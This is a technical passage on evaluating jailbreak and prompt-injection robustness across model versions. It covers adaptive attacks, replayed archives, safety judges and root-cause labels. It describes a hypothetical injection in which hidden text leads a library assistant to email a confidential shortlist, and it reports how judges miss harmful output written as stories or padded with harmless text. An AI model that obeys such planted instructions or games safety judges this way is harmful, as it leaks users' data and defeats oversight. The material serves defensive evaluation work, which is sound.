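A developer that had only replayed the known attacks would have badly overestimated the October release's security. The 81% shows that this release was easy to attack, but not that it was less safe than the earlier one. CAISI reported no equivalent search against the earlier release, which might have done just as badly or worse.

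Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, Meta-SecAlign, trains a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against it was 2%, and the adaptive attack reached 96%. The adaptive results apply to a determined attacker with ample computing power. The team chose whichever attack it thought most likely to beat each defence, and in some tests the attack could use the confidence scores of the filter it had to evade.

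*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a later study, is more useful for comparing versions because it tested several versions of one model in the same way. The team started with Qwen3.6-27B, a downloadable model, and trained three defended versions of it: one with Meta-SecAlign, one with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, and one with the team's own method, SecOPD. They tested all four models on SEP, a collection of about 9,100 tasks with instructions planted in their data. For the optimised attack, they trained a separate attacking model against each version. The table gives the success rates.

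| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed attacks | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% |

The two columns count successes differently. A fixed attack counted as successful on a task if any of its six variants worked. The attacking model wrote ten injections for each of 1,024 tasks and needed only one per task to work. But the extra tries probably explain little of the jump for Meta-SecAlign. The best single variant succeeded on 23.5% of tasks, and at least one of the six succeeded on only 28.9%, so a few more variants of the same sort would have added few successes.

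On this test the fixed attacks put the four versions in the right order but got the size of the differences wrong. Meta-SecAlign looked like a large improvement on the undefended model, but was hardly any improvement against an attacker who could adapt. AgentDojo's fixed attack was even less informative, giving 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign and 4.7% for SecOPD. GRPO had the lowest figure there, 0.7%, but it completed only 82.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 92.8% for the undefended model. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore be lost ability, although a ten-point loss can't account for most of the fall from the undefended model's 26.7%.

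Two of the SecOPD researchers had also worked on Meta-SecAlign, so they had no obvious wish to make it look bad, though they had an interest in seeing its replacement succeed. Peng and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may break SecOPD.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks isn't always this wide. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most successful fixed attack against each defence on a small Qwen model succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. These figures may overstate the increase, because the team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40 that it had selected as vulnerable. On a small Llama model the increase was 11.5 points. All four teams found that adaptive attacks do better, but how much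 better depends on the defence, the effort behind the attack and the choice of cases.

### Rerunning a published method

A fresh attack is a fair comparison only if the tester uses the same method on both model versions. This is straightforward if the tester still has the original attack software. If the old model's result comes from a paper, someone has to rebuild the attack, and Jailbreak Foundry found that a rebuilt attack may score several points higher or lower than the published result.

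Fang and colleagues also measured how much the original code helps. They rebuilt each of five attacks twice, once from its paper alone and once from the paper and the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The code added about five percentage points for a simple template and almost 49 for an elaborate multi-turn attack. The team chose several of these attacks because their rebuilt versions had beaten the published figures by the widest margins, so the average benefit across all attacks is probably smaller.

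The code mostly supplied details that the papers had left out, such as default settings, message layout and the rules for retrying after an error. These details can matter as much as the main idea. One rebuilt attack remained 16 points below its published figure although its logic matched the original, and the team suspected differences in message formatting and response limits. Another scored 20 points above its published figure, largely because the rebuilt version retried more reliably.

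For these five attacks, the papers reported an average of 77.0%, about nine points less than the rebuilt versions achieved with the code. A developer that used the published figures for version 1 and ran the rebuilt attacks on version 2 could therefore report a nine-point regression even if the two models were identical. It should run the same software on both. If version 1 is no longer available, it can at least run the rebuilt attack on a downloadable model that the original paper also tested and compare the result with the published figure.

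Even a perfect rerun tests only one attack method. When Fang's team ran all 30 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, six never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. A comparison based only on any of those six would have shown no successful attacks on the model.

### How an archive goes out of date

An archive also loses value as attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues studied this with about 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023. Roughly 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and the rest came from online forums and similar sources. The team had no record of how often people used each jailbreak on the website, so it estimated usage from the votes. For each day, it drew ten jailbreaks at random. Half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices who copy popular ones. The other half favoured those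 gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest ones.

The team used the first month of data to train a detector, a program that flags jailbreaks before they reach the model, and then left the detector unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. An archive that stopped in March 2023 would likewise have become a poorer sample of the jailbreaks in circulation by December.

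The change was gradual enough that the detector missed only 0.3% when the team retrained it every week on its own past decisions. But the team also tested the retrained detector on two families of automated attack that were absent from the data. Of the attacks that had produced harmful responses, it caught only 10% in one family and 14% in the other. An archive probably also ages slowly while people vary familiar jailbreaks, and abruptly when a new kind appears.

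This evidence is indirect because a detector can miss a jailbreak that the target model would have refused, and votes are an imperfect measure of how often a jailbreak is used. The data also leave out multi-turn attacks and attacks written for a single harmful request, which may change faster or slower. Gray Swan addresses ageing by holding further competitions, with quarterly updates that add new scenarios and the latest models.

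### When replay is the right test

Replay remains the best way to check whether a known weakness has been fixed. If an archived attack still works on the new version, the weakness is still there, and the developer can tell without a theory about attackers. The test is also small enough to run on every candidate release. Replaying Gray Swan's 2,679 attacks once on each of 13 models takes about 35,000 runs, while the competition that produced them took about 272,000 attempts and $40,000 in prizes.

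Replay also gives both versions exactly the same text, so a difference in results cannot be due to a more skilful tester, as it could be with fresh attacks. On a selection of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. A developer that had used only the search would have thought the defence was stronger than it was, because some attacks failed only through the limits of the search.

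Many people who misuse models don't adapt their attacks. The novices in Piet's simulation copy a popular jailbreak and paste in their request. A current archive of popular jailbreaks is close to what a model would face from such users.

Replaying old attacks can mislead people who use the results to judge overall safety. Dziemian reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was much more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gray Swan replayed its archive. Participants in the competition had attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable of the 13 models, but not Gemini 3 Pro. The archive therefore included attacks that Gray Swan had kept because they broke the older model, but none designed for the newer one. Google could fairly conclude that Gemini 3 Pro resists many attacks that worked on other models. To compare how well the two models resist people who are trying to break them, someone would have to let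 people attack Gemini 3 Pro directly.

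## What a verdict means when the judge changes

A verdict depends on a *success criterion*, which defines what counts as a successful attack, and on a judge that applies it. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the criterion as the verdict an expert in the relevant policy would give, and the judge as an approximation of that verdict. Changing either can change the success rate. The rate can also change when both stay the same, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new version's responses.

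### Three definitions of success

Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates, and one reason they give is that studies define success differently. In some studies the model only has to avoid an explicit refusal. In others it has to make a real attempt at an answer, or its response has to achieve the harmful goal.

Suppose a tester asks Folio-2, the library's assistant, who committed the murder in a novel where the doctor is guilty. Spoilers stand in for harmful content, and the table gives the verdict on five possible responses under three criteria.

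| Folio-2's response | Did not refuse | Gave harmful content | Gave usable harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't give away the ending." | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| "What a book! Hardly anyone guesses." | Success | Failure | Failure |
| "The gardener did it." (false) | Success | Success | Failure |
| "I can't name the murderer, but only the doctor could have poisoned the tea." | Failure | Success | Success |
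| "The doctor did it." | Success | Success | Success |

The attack succeeds 60% of the time if success means the model doesn't refuse, 60% if it means the model gives harmful content, and 40% if that content must also be usable. The two 60% figures come from different sets of responses, so two testers can report the same rate without having measured the same thing.

Responses like the fourth are common in real tests. Franco read a random sample of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. About a fifth of the responses opened by refusing, objecting or offering to educate, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge that read only the opening lines would have misclassified the ones that complied.

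MLCommons handles mixed responses by giving each one two scores from 0 to 2. *Legitimisation* measures how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and *enablement* measures how much practical help it gives. In nine of the eleven harm categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts. A response that condemns fraud and then explains how to commit it is therefore a violation.

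The rule that converts scores into verdicts is in a separate document from the scoring guide. If MLCommons changes the rule, it can apply the new one to stored scores without judging the responses again. The scores are less reliable than the verdicts, though. When nine people rated the same 40 responses, the reliability of their ratings was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for the legitimisation score and 0.63 for the enablement score.

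A new criterion can change the success rate even if no judge makes a mistake, as when Mitra's rate for Gemma 3 fell by half. Judge error is a separate problem, and it remains when the criterion stays the same.

### How judge error changes a success rate

A judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

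$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the failures that it miscounts.

In one example, attacks on systems A and B both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each, but the measured success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. Because half the responses are real successes, 80% accuracy means that the judge's true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.6, and the measured rate is half of TPR + FPR. This gives a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for A, and 90% and 30% for B. Of 100 responses from A, the judge correctly flags 38 of the 50 real successes and wrongly flags eight failures, making 46. For B, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 15, making 60. If A and B were successive versions of a model,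 the developer would report a 14-point regression even though the true success rate had not changed.

If the judge makes the same errors on both versions, the formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}_2) - \mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}_1) = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)$$

The judge then ranks the versions correctly on average, as long as its TPR is higher than its FPR, but it understates the difference between them. With A's error rates, a real ten-point regression would appear as six points.

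Judges probably make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often marked one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. Errors can also vary with the attack, because some jailbreaks may produce more of the nonsense that judges sometimes count as harmful.

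### What tests of judges have found

A response's style alone can change a judge's error rate. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 responses from JailbreakBench, half of them labeled harmful by humans. A language model then rewrote the responses as bullet points, news reports and stories. New human labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses were harmful. But HarmBench's judge missed 36% of the harmful responses when they were written as stories, up from 12% in their original form.

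The next table shows the success rate each judge would report, on average, if the true rate were 20%, calculated from the error rates in this test.

| Judge | Original style | Story style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 35% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 18% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29% | 34% |
| WildGuard | 29% | 22% |

If a developer's new version answered in story form, the developer would see an improvement with three of these judges and a regression with Llama Guard 3, even though the version's safety had not changed. Replacing HarmBench's judge with ShieldGemma between versions would cut the measured rate almost in half. These figures are rough because one response out of 50 changes an error rate by two percentage points.

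ShieldGemma comes closest to the true 20% in the original style, yet it was the least accurate of the four judges. It missed half the harmful responses, and its false positives happened to make up most of the shortfall. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether the items that models recommend exist in a given catalogue, also found that a judge's errors partly cancelled. The judge made eight false positives and 16 false negatives, but the measured rate was only four points off. Even if a judge's errors cancel on one model version, they may not on the next.

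Adding harmless text to a response can also mislead a judge. Eiras and colleagues appended a long harmless answer to each response. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, then missed every harmful one. HarmBench's judge missed 24% of them, and 94% when the added text was much longer. These were deliberate attacks on the judges, but a new model version that surrounds harmful content with more explanation might have a similar, milder effect.

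*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses to real attacks. The team sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four downloadable models, both plainly and with four jailbreak methods. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT flagged responses as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the response wouldn't have worked. By this criterion, Folio-2's false accusation of the gardener would count as a success.

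People considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts match its description of the ratings.) The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy also depended on the target model. With plain requests, HarmBench's judge correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model.

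The title overstates the problem for ordinary tests. The study included only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as successful attacks, which left out the plain refusals that make up most responses and are easy to judge. The study also can't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it hadn't flagged.

False positives distort results most when an attack makes many tries and needs only one success. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless responses, and its errors were independent, it would have a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 1,000 harmless responses. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the team accounted for false positives and the lowest afterwards.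 A developer who gave the attacker more tries against version 2 than against version 1 would record more false successes against version 2, along with any real ones.

MLCommons found that its judge, a group of language models working in stages, wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of violations. Maple and colleagues had tuned the judge to miss few violations, which tends to produce more false positives. They chose and checked it using 859 human-labelled responses, most of them labelled by only one person.

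The judge's errors may also have differed between plain requests and attacks. Three of the eight models appeared safer under attack than on plain requests, and Maple and colleagues suggest that the judge may have failed to understand some disguised responses. Other explanations are that the models recognised the attacks or couldn't follow them. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. MLCommons grades models relative to a reference model, which removes some of the error the models share, but Maple and colleagues accept that error that varies between models may remain.

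### Correcting the measured rate

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true success rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For systems A and B, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for B, so the false regression disappears.

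The correction works only if the judge's TPR is higher than its FPR, a condition stated in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). It is nearly useless for a judge that does little better than chance, because it magnifies errors in the measured rate when the TPR and FPR are close. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one.

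The judge's error rates on one model version may also be wrong for the next. If the developer measured the judge's errors on A and applied them to B, the corrected rate for B would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. The correction would increase the false regression from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them.

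This assumption fails for the MLCommons figures. With a TPR of 83.6% and an FPR of 37.9%, the corrected rate of unsafe responses would be an impossible −59% for plain requests and −42% under attack. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones should flag at least 37.9% overall, but the measured rates were only 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must have had a far lower false positive rate on the benchmark than on the labelled responses, probably because the labelled set came from jailbreak attempts and contained more responses that were hard to judge.

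The correction is also unreliable when the judge's error rates are estimated from few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied it to results for MovieLens, a film catalogue, with only three labels to estimate one of the error rates, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Even 50 labels can be too few. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90%, reports a success rate of 20%, and wrongly flags five of 50 safe responses. The corrected success rate is 12.5%. But five out of 50 is consistent with an FPR anywhere from about 3% to 22%, which puts the corrected rate anywhere from about 20% to below zero.

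Testers should therefore include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates when they calculate a margin of error for the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by simulation. Its judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points, and the team had 164 labelled pairs to check it against. In each of 10,000 rounds, the team redrew the papers at random, redrew the judge's two error rates to reflect the small number of labels, and recalculated the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results gave the margin of error. A tester comparing model versions could redraw harmful goals instead of papers and calculate the difference between versions in each round. The method still assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on labelled and unlabelled responses, which more rounds of simulation can't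 test.

### A panel of five judges

Using several judges reduces dependence on any one model's mistakes. Franco used five models from five companies and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of them judged the response harmful. The panel scored 6,840 attempts that another model had flagged during the attacks. GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of them harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. Gemini agreed with each of the others on 53% to 59% of attempts, while the others agreed with one another on 81% to 89%.

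The choice of judges therefore strongly affects the result. When Gemini votes against an attack, as it does 80% of the time, the attack counts as successful only if all four other judges vote for it. Replacing Gemini with a judge more like the others would raise the success rates even if the target models stayed the same.

Under the formula for judge error, the panel shrinks the gaps between models if its error rates are the same for all of them, and it can create or reverse a gap if they differ. The formula therefore doesn't support Franco's argument that the panel's biases shift every model's rate in the same direction and leave the gaps intact because the same panel judges every model.

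Franco kept every judge's verdict and could therefore recount the results with a different number of votes required. With four votes required, the success rate is 2.4 points higher against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 4.8, but with one vote required it is 0.5 points lower. Franco acknowledges that the order of these two models depends on the voting rule. Fable 5's rank is more secure because it has the lowest rate under every rule.

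Requiring all five judges to agree removes 76% of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 but 50% of those against Fable 5.1. Gemini probably cast most of the deciding votes. Fable 5.1's harmful responses may have been more blatant, or Gemini may be more likely to overlook harmful content written in Opus 4.8's style. Deciding between these explanations would require human labels for both models' responses, and Franco read only small samples.

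Recounting the votes can't reveal mistakes that all the judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. One judge was right on 54% of responses overall, but on only 17% of those that the other three all misjudged. Those judges were older and mostly smaller than the models on Franco's panel, and the panel's models may share fewer mistakes.

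The panel saw only attempts that a first judge had flagged, and that judge changed during the study. In one attack, which searches through many variations of a prompt, Qwen3.7 Max flagged the responses from Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but the model writing the attacks flagged those from Fable 5.1. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the flagged attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 54.4% for Opus 4.8 and 59.9% for Fable 5. If the new judge flagged only the clearest cases, the panel missed more of the successes against Fable 5.1, and that model's attack success rate is too low relative to the other two. Checking this would require scoring the unflagged responses.

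### Judging both versions again

A tester comparing two versions should first write down the success criterion, then use one judge, with the same weights, instructions and settings throughout, to score the old version's stored responses and the new version's responses. If the judge is a hosted model, the tester should score both sets in the same session. The judge should receive complete responses, including those an earlier judge didn't flag, with nothing to show which version wrote them.

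People should then label a random sample from each version without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could influence them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* notes that its labelling form displayed the verdict and names this as a weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target model and, where appropriate, for each attack method.

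The sample should include responses that the judge didn't flag as well as those it did. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 1,000 responses from each version, so the measured success rate is 20% for both. People label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses from each. For version 1, they find real successes in 60 of the flagged responses and three of the unflagged ones. The estimated true rate is

$$0.20 \times 0.60 + 0.80 \times 0.03 = 14.4\%$$

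For version 2, they find 80 real successes among the flagged responses they check and three among the unflagged ones, which gives a rate of 18.4%. The judge's verdicts alone would not have shown this four-point rise. The calculation can't give a negative rate, because it uses the share of real successes among flagged and unflagged responses instead of the judge's true and false positive rates.

The four-point rise is still uncertain. Three successes in 100 unflagged responses are consistent with a true share from under 1% to more than 8%. Unflagged responses make up 80% of the total, so the successes among them could add from half a point to seven points to either version's rate. The tester should therefore focus any extra labelling on the unflagged responses.

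The archive should keep the old verdicts so that readers can connect the new results with earlier reports. If the judge is a panel or gives several scores, the archive should also keep each vote and score.

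## Root-cause labels and how to test them

A verdict records that an attack worked, but a developer who wants to repair the weakness also needs to know why. Many archives label their successful attacks to explain this, often with quite different kinds of label. Suppose the library now lets Folio-2 read documents and send email. A publisher's press kit contains a line of hidden text, worded as a note from the head librarian, telling any assistant to email the unpublished shortlist for the library's crime-writing prize to an outside address. In a test, a librarian asks Folio-2 to summarise the press kit, and Folio-2 sends the shortlist. An archive could label this attack in four ways.

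| Kind of label | In this case |
|---|---|
| Harm sought | Disclosure of confidential information |
| Technique used | An instruction hidden in a document, posing as a note from the head librarian |
| Component that failed | The model, the filter that screens documents, the permissions of the email tool, or the test itself |
| Reason it failed | If it was the filter, perhaps that it reads only visible text |

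The first two labels describe the attack, and a tester can usually identify them from the attack record. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) treated them as independent. *SoK* (2026), Damianakis and Psounis's classification of prompt injections, further divides technique into how an attacker words the text, how the text reaches the model and how the attacker found it.

Only the last two are *root-cause labels*, meaning claims about why the attempt succeeded. An archive that lists "prompt injection" as the root cause has mislabeled a technique, because the technique is the same whichever component failed.

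### Testing the candidate causes

The attack record is consistent with a fault in any of the four candidate components. Folio-2 may treat text in documents as instructions. The filter may have missed the hidden line. The email tool's permissions may be too broad, since it can write to any address. Or the tester may have set up the test wrongly by pasting the press kit into the librarian's message, when the real service would deliver it as an attachment.

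Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can separate these by reading the transcript, because it doesn't show whether a factor caused the failure or just happened alongside it. The tester has to change one factor, replay the attack and see whether the outcome changes. Folio-2's responses vary, so each condition needs many replays. The table gives invented results for 100 replays per condition.

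| Condition | Folio-2 tries to send the shortlist | The shortlist leaves the library |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 60 | 60 |
| Press kit delivered as an attachment | 57 | 57 |
| Attachment, plus a notice that it contains no instructions for Folio-2 | 9 | 9 |
| Attachment, plus an unrelated notice of the same length | 59 | 59 |
| Attachment, with the hidden line made visible | 2 | 2 |
| Attachment, with email limited to library addresses | 58 | 0 |

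The tester should check the set-up first, because a model that follows text in its user's message is usually doing its job. Correcting the delivery cut the count only from 60 to 57, so the wrong set-up explains little. If the count had fallen to almost nothing, the fault would have been mainly in the test. Delivery could easily have mattered more. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which moving identical false claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from users, tools or memory raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points.

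The notice about instructions cuts the count from 57 to 9, which supports the first candidate, that Folio-2 doesn't properly separate material it should read from orders it should follow. The unrelated notice makes no real difference, so the drop is unlikely to be due to extra text distracting Folio-2 from the planted line.

When the tester makes the hidden line visible, the count falls to 2. According to its log, the filter blocked the press kit in 97 of those runs, so the fall comes from the filter and not from a change in Folio-2's behaviour. This supports the explanation that the filter failed because it doesn't read hidden text. Forcing the filter to block the press kit would also have stopped the attack, but the tester wouldn't have learned why the filter had let the press kit through.

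Limiting the email tool does not change what Folio-2 tries to do, but it stops the shortlist from leaving the library. Whether the tool's original permission was a cause therefore depends on how the evaluation defines a successful attack. The permission is irrelevant if the attack succeeds when Folio-2 obeys the planted instruction, but it is as necessary as the other two faults if the attack succeeds only when the shortlist gets out.

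### When several causes are jointly necessary

Under the second criterion, the attack must get through three components in turn:

$$P(\text{disclosure}) = P(\text{filter misses}) \times P(\text{model obeys} \mid \text{filter misses}) \times P(\text{tool permits} \mid \text{model obeys})$$

With the corrected set-up, this is 1 × 0.57 × 1, or 57%. Perfectly repairing any one component would bring it to zero, so a tester who credits each component with the drop from repairing it counts the same 57 points three times.

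Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, avoids double counting with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among participants who produce a result together. Here, the tester would imagine adding the three faults one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. Nothing leaves the library until the third fault is present, so the last fault added gets all 57 points. Each fault comes last in two of the six orders, so its average share is 19 points. The shares now add up to 57, but the library can't choose a repair from them alone, because limiting the email tool may take five minutes while retraining the model could take months.

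Changing one factor at a time can also miss a real cause. If Folio-2 could publish the shortlist on the library's website as well as email it, closing either route alone might leave the disclosure rate at 57%. The tester would have to close both routes to see that these permissions contribute to the disclosures.

Even with all these results, choosing one component to label requires a convention. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs by AI agents and labelled the earliest point at which each failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blamed that component. By their rule, if the library had a program that checked outgoing email, that program would be blamed for Folio-2's decision. Another team might blame the model, and the labels in the two archives would then differ even though the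 failures were the same.

### Replaying an agent from partway through

In a long agent run, the decision that leads to harm usually comes at an earlier step than the harmful action. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to grant a refund and then issues it. Labeling the refund step as the root cause would miss the earlier decision.

Shah's method keeps the steps before a chosen point, resamples the step at that point many times from the same model, and lets the agent continue from there. If bad outcomes become much rarer, the run could still have been saved at that point. But resampling an early step also regenerates everything after it, including the decision that caused the failure, so a harmless early step can look like the cause. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still makes a measurable difference. The method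 found the right step in an artificial test with a known answer. In another artificial test, where two steps had to go wrong together, it overstated their combined effect, while Shapley values gave them nearly equal shares (0.44 and 0.45) and gave the irrelevant third step about zero. Shah has not yet validated either method on real attacks.

Restarting a run partway through also requires restoring everything that affected the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's environment at 24 points and restarted it five times from each, using a fixed script instead of a model. The restarts departed from the original run at nine of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time, even though the five restarts from each point always agreed with one another. The saved copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided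 when a tool would fail. Once the team saved that too, every restart matched the original. They found no measured check of this kind reported for any of the earlier replay methods they examined. The final score never differed in their experiment, so it is unclear how often such a fault would lead to a wrong label, but comparing an unedited restart with the original run is an easy precaution.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle to agents that had failed ordinary tasks. Its system guesses which step went wrong, edits the instructions or the plan at that point, and reruns the task from there. These reruns confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the guesses, depending on task difficulty. *DoVer* also reports that several different edits could each rescue the same run. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the edit fixes the failure, but weaker evidence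 that the edited step was the only thing wrong.

### What cause labels add to a comparison

Suppose an archive holds 100 successful attacks on Folio-2. Ninety are rewordings of the hidden note, and the other ten exploit five other weaknesses. If the developer makes the filter read hidden text, a replay on Folio-3 may show a 90% fall in successes while five of the six weaknesses remain. Counting weaknesses as well as prompts would show that only one had been fixed. Near-duplicates are common enough that Damianakis and Psounis left one large competition out of their main counts because its variants would have dominated them.

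A cause label also predicts which attacks a repair should stop. If the filter failed because it ignores hidden text, the repair should stop other instructions hidden in the same way, whatever their content. If the repair stops only the archived wording, either the label was wrong or the repair was too narrow.

Labels for components matter most when a new version changes more than the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains its model to refuse, screens requests and responses with separate classifiers, and bans abusive accounts. The developer also adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data of the model and the classifiers, and updates them every 24 hours. When a stored attack stops working on such a system, either the model or a classifier could be the cause.

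A developer can find out whether the model or the filter caused an improvement by testing the old and new versions of each in every combination. Suppose 100 stored injections succeed 60 times with the old model and old filter, 56 times with the new model and old filter, 4 times with the old model and new filter, and 3 times with both replaced. The new filter accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and anyone who uses the new model without it will be almost as exposed as before. An outside tester of a hosted model usually can't run these combinations and should report only that the whole system improved.

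Label counts need a comparison group too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at 9,199 successful attacks from a public test of agents and found that 84.9% had reached the agent through a response from an online service, with the rest coming through local files and similar sources. This doesn't show that agents trust online services too much, because 84.6% of the labelled test tasks used that route. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it sought, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for online services as for other routes, with a margin of error from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between the routes. This comparison requires an archive that labels failed attacks as well as successful ones.

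### The MLCommons taxonomy

The MLCommons taxonomy sorts jailbreaks by how they manipulate a model. It has four families, divided into eight categories and then into 17 mechanisms. The categories include "Role-Play and Template Jailbreaks" and "Content Framing & Deception". Fixed rules assign each attack to its single dominant mechanism, and the harm sought is classified separately. Maple and colleagues took the taxonomy unchanged from an earlier methodological report.

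A stable classification helps because the mix of attacks can change between releases of a benchmark. Suppose role-play succeeds 40% of the time against a model and encoded requests succeed 10% of the time. If the first release uses equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 25%. If the next release uses role-play for a fifth of its attacks and encoded requests for the rest, the rate falls to 16% even though the model hasn't changed. Comparing the releases category by category removes the false improvement.

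The taxonomy also shows gaps in coverage. Version 1.0 of the benchmark implemented 12 attacks, with at least one in every category, but Maple and colleagues excluded one from the results because their judge couldn't handle it. Each of the remaining 11 attacks belongs to one mechanism, so at least six of the 17 mechanisms have no results. If a later release fills those gaps, a fair comparison would leave out the newly covered mechanisms.

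Labelling each attack with a single mechanism keeps the categories from overlapping, so their totals add up, but it leaves combined attacks only partly described. Damianakis and Psounis allow several labels per attack, and found that only 38.3% of 4,663 prompt-injection templates belonged to just one of their six classes. If an attack combines role-play with an encoding and stops working on the next version, an evaluator who sees only the label "role-play" may credit the developer with fixing the wrong weakness. An archive could keep the dominant mechanism for counting and list the others beside it.

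A label for an attack's mechanism, such as "role-play", is still a technique label because it describes what the attacker did to the model. The same role-play might succeed on one system because the model's training was weak and on another because the filter was switched off. MLCommons tests only a system's inputs and outputs, so its results can't distinguish between these causes. Damianakis and Psounis pair each class of attack with a property of language models that they think it exploits, but they derived these pairs from how models work in general, so applying one to a particular failure still requires a test.

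### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known theory of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei and colleagues, 2023), which proposes two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes both. Under *competing objectives*, developers train a model both to be helpful and to avoid harm, and the attacker finds a request for which the model puts helpfulness first, such as a harmful question presented as a lesson. Under *mismatched generalisation*, the model's initial training covered far more kinds of text than its safety training, so it may understand a request in a rare encoding without having learned to refuse it.

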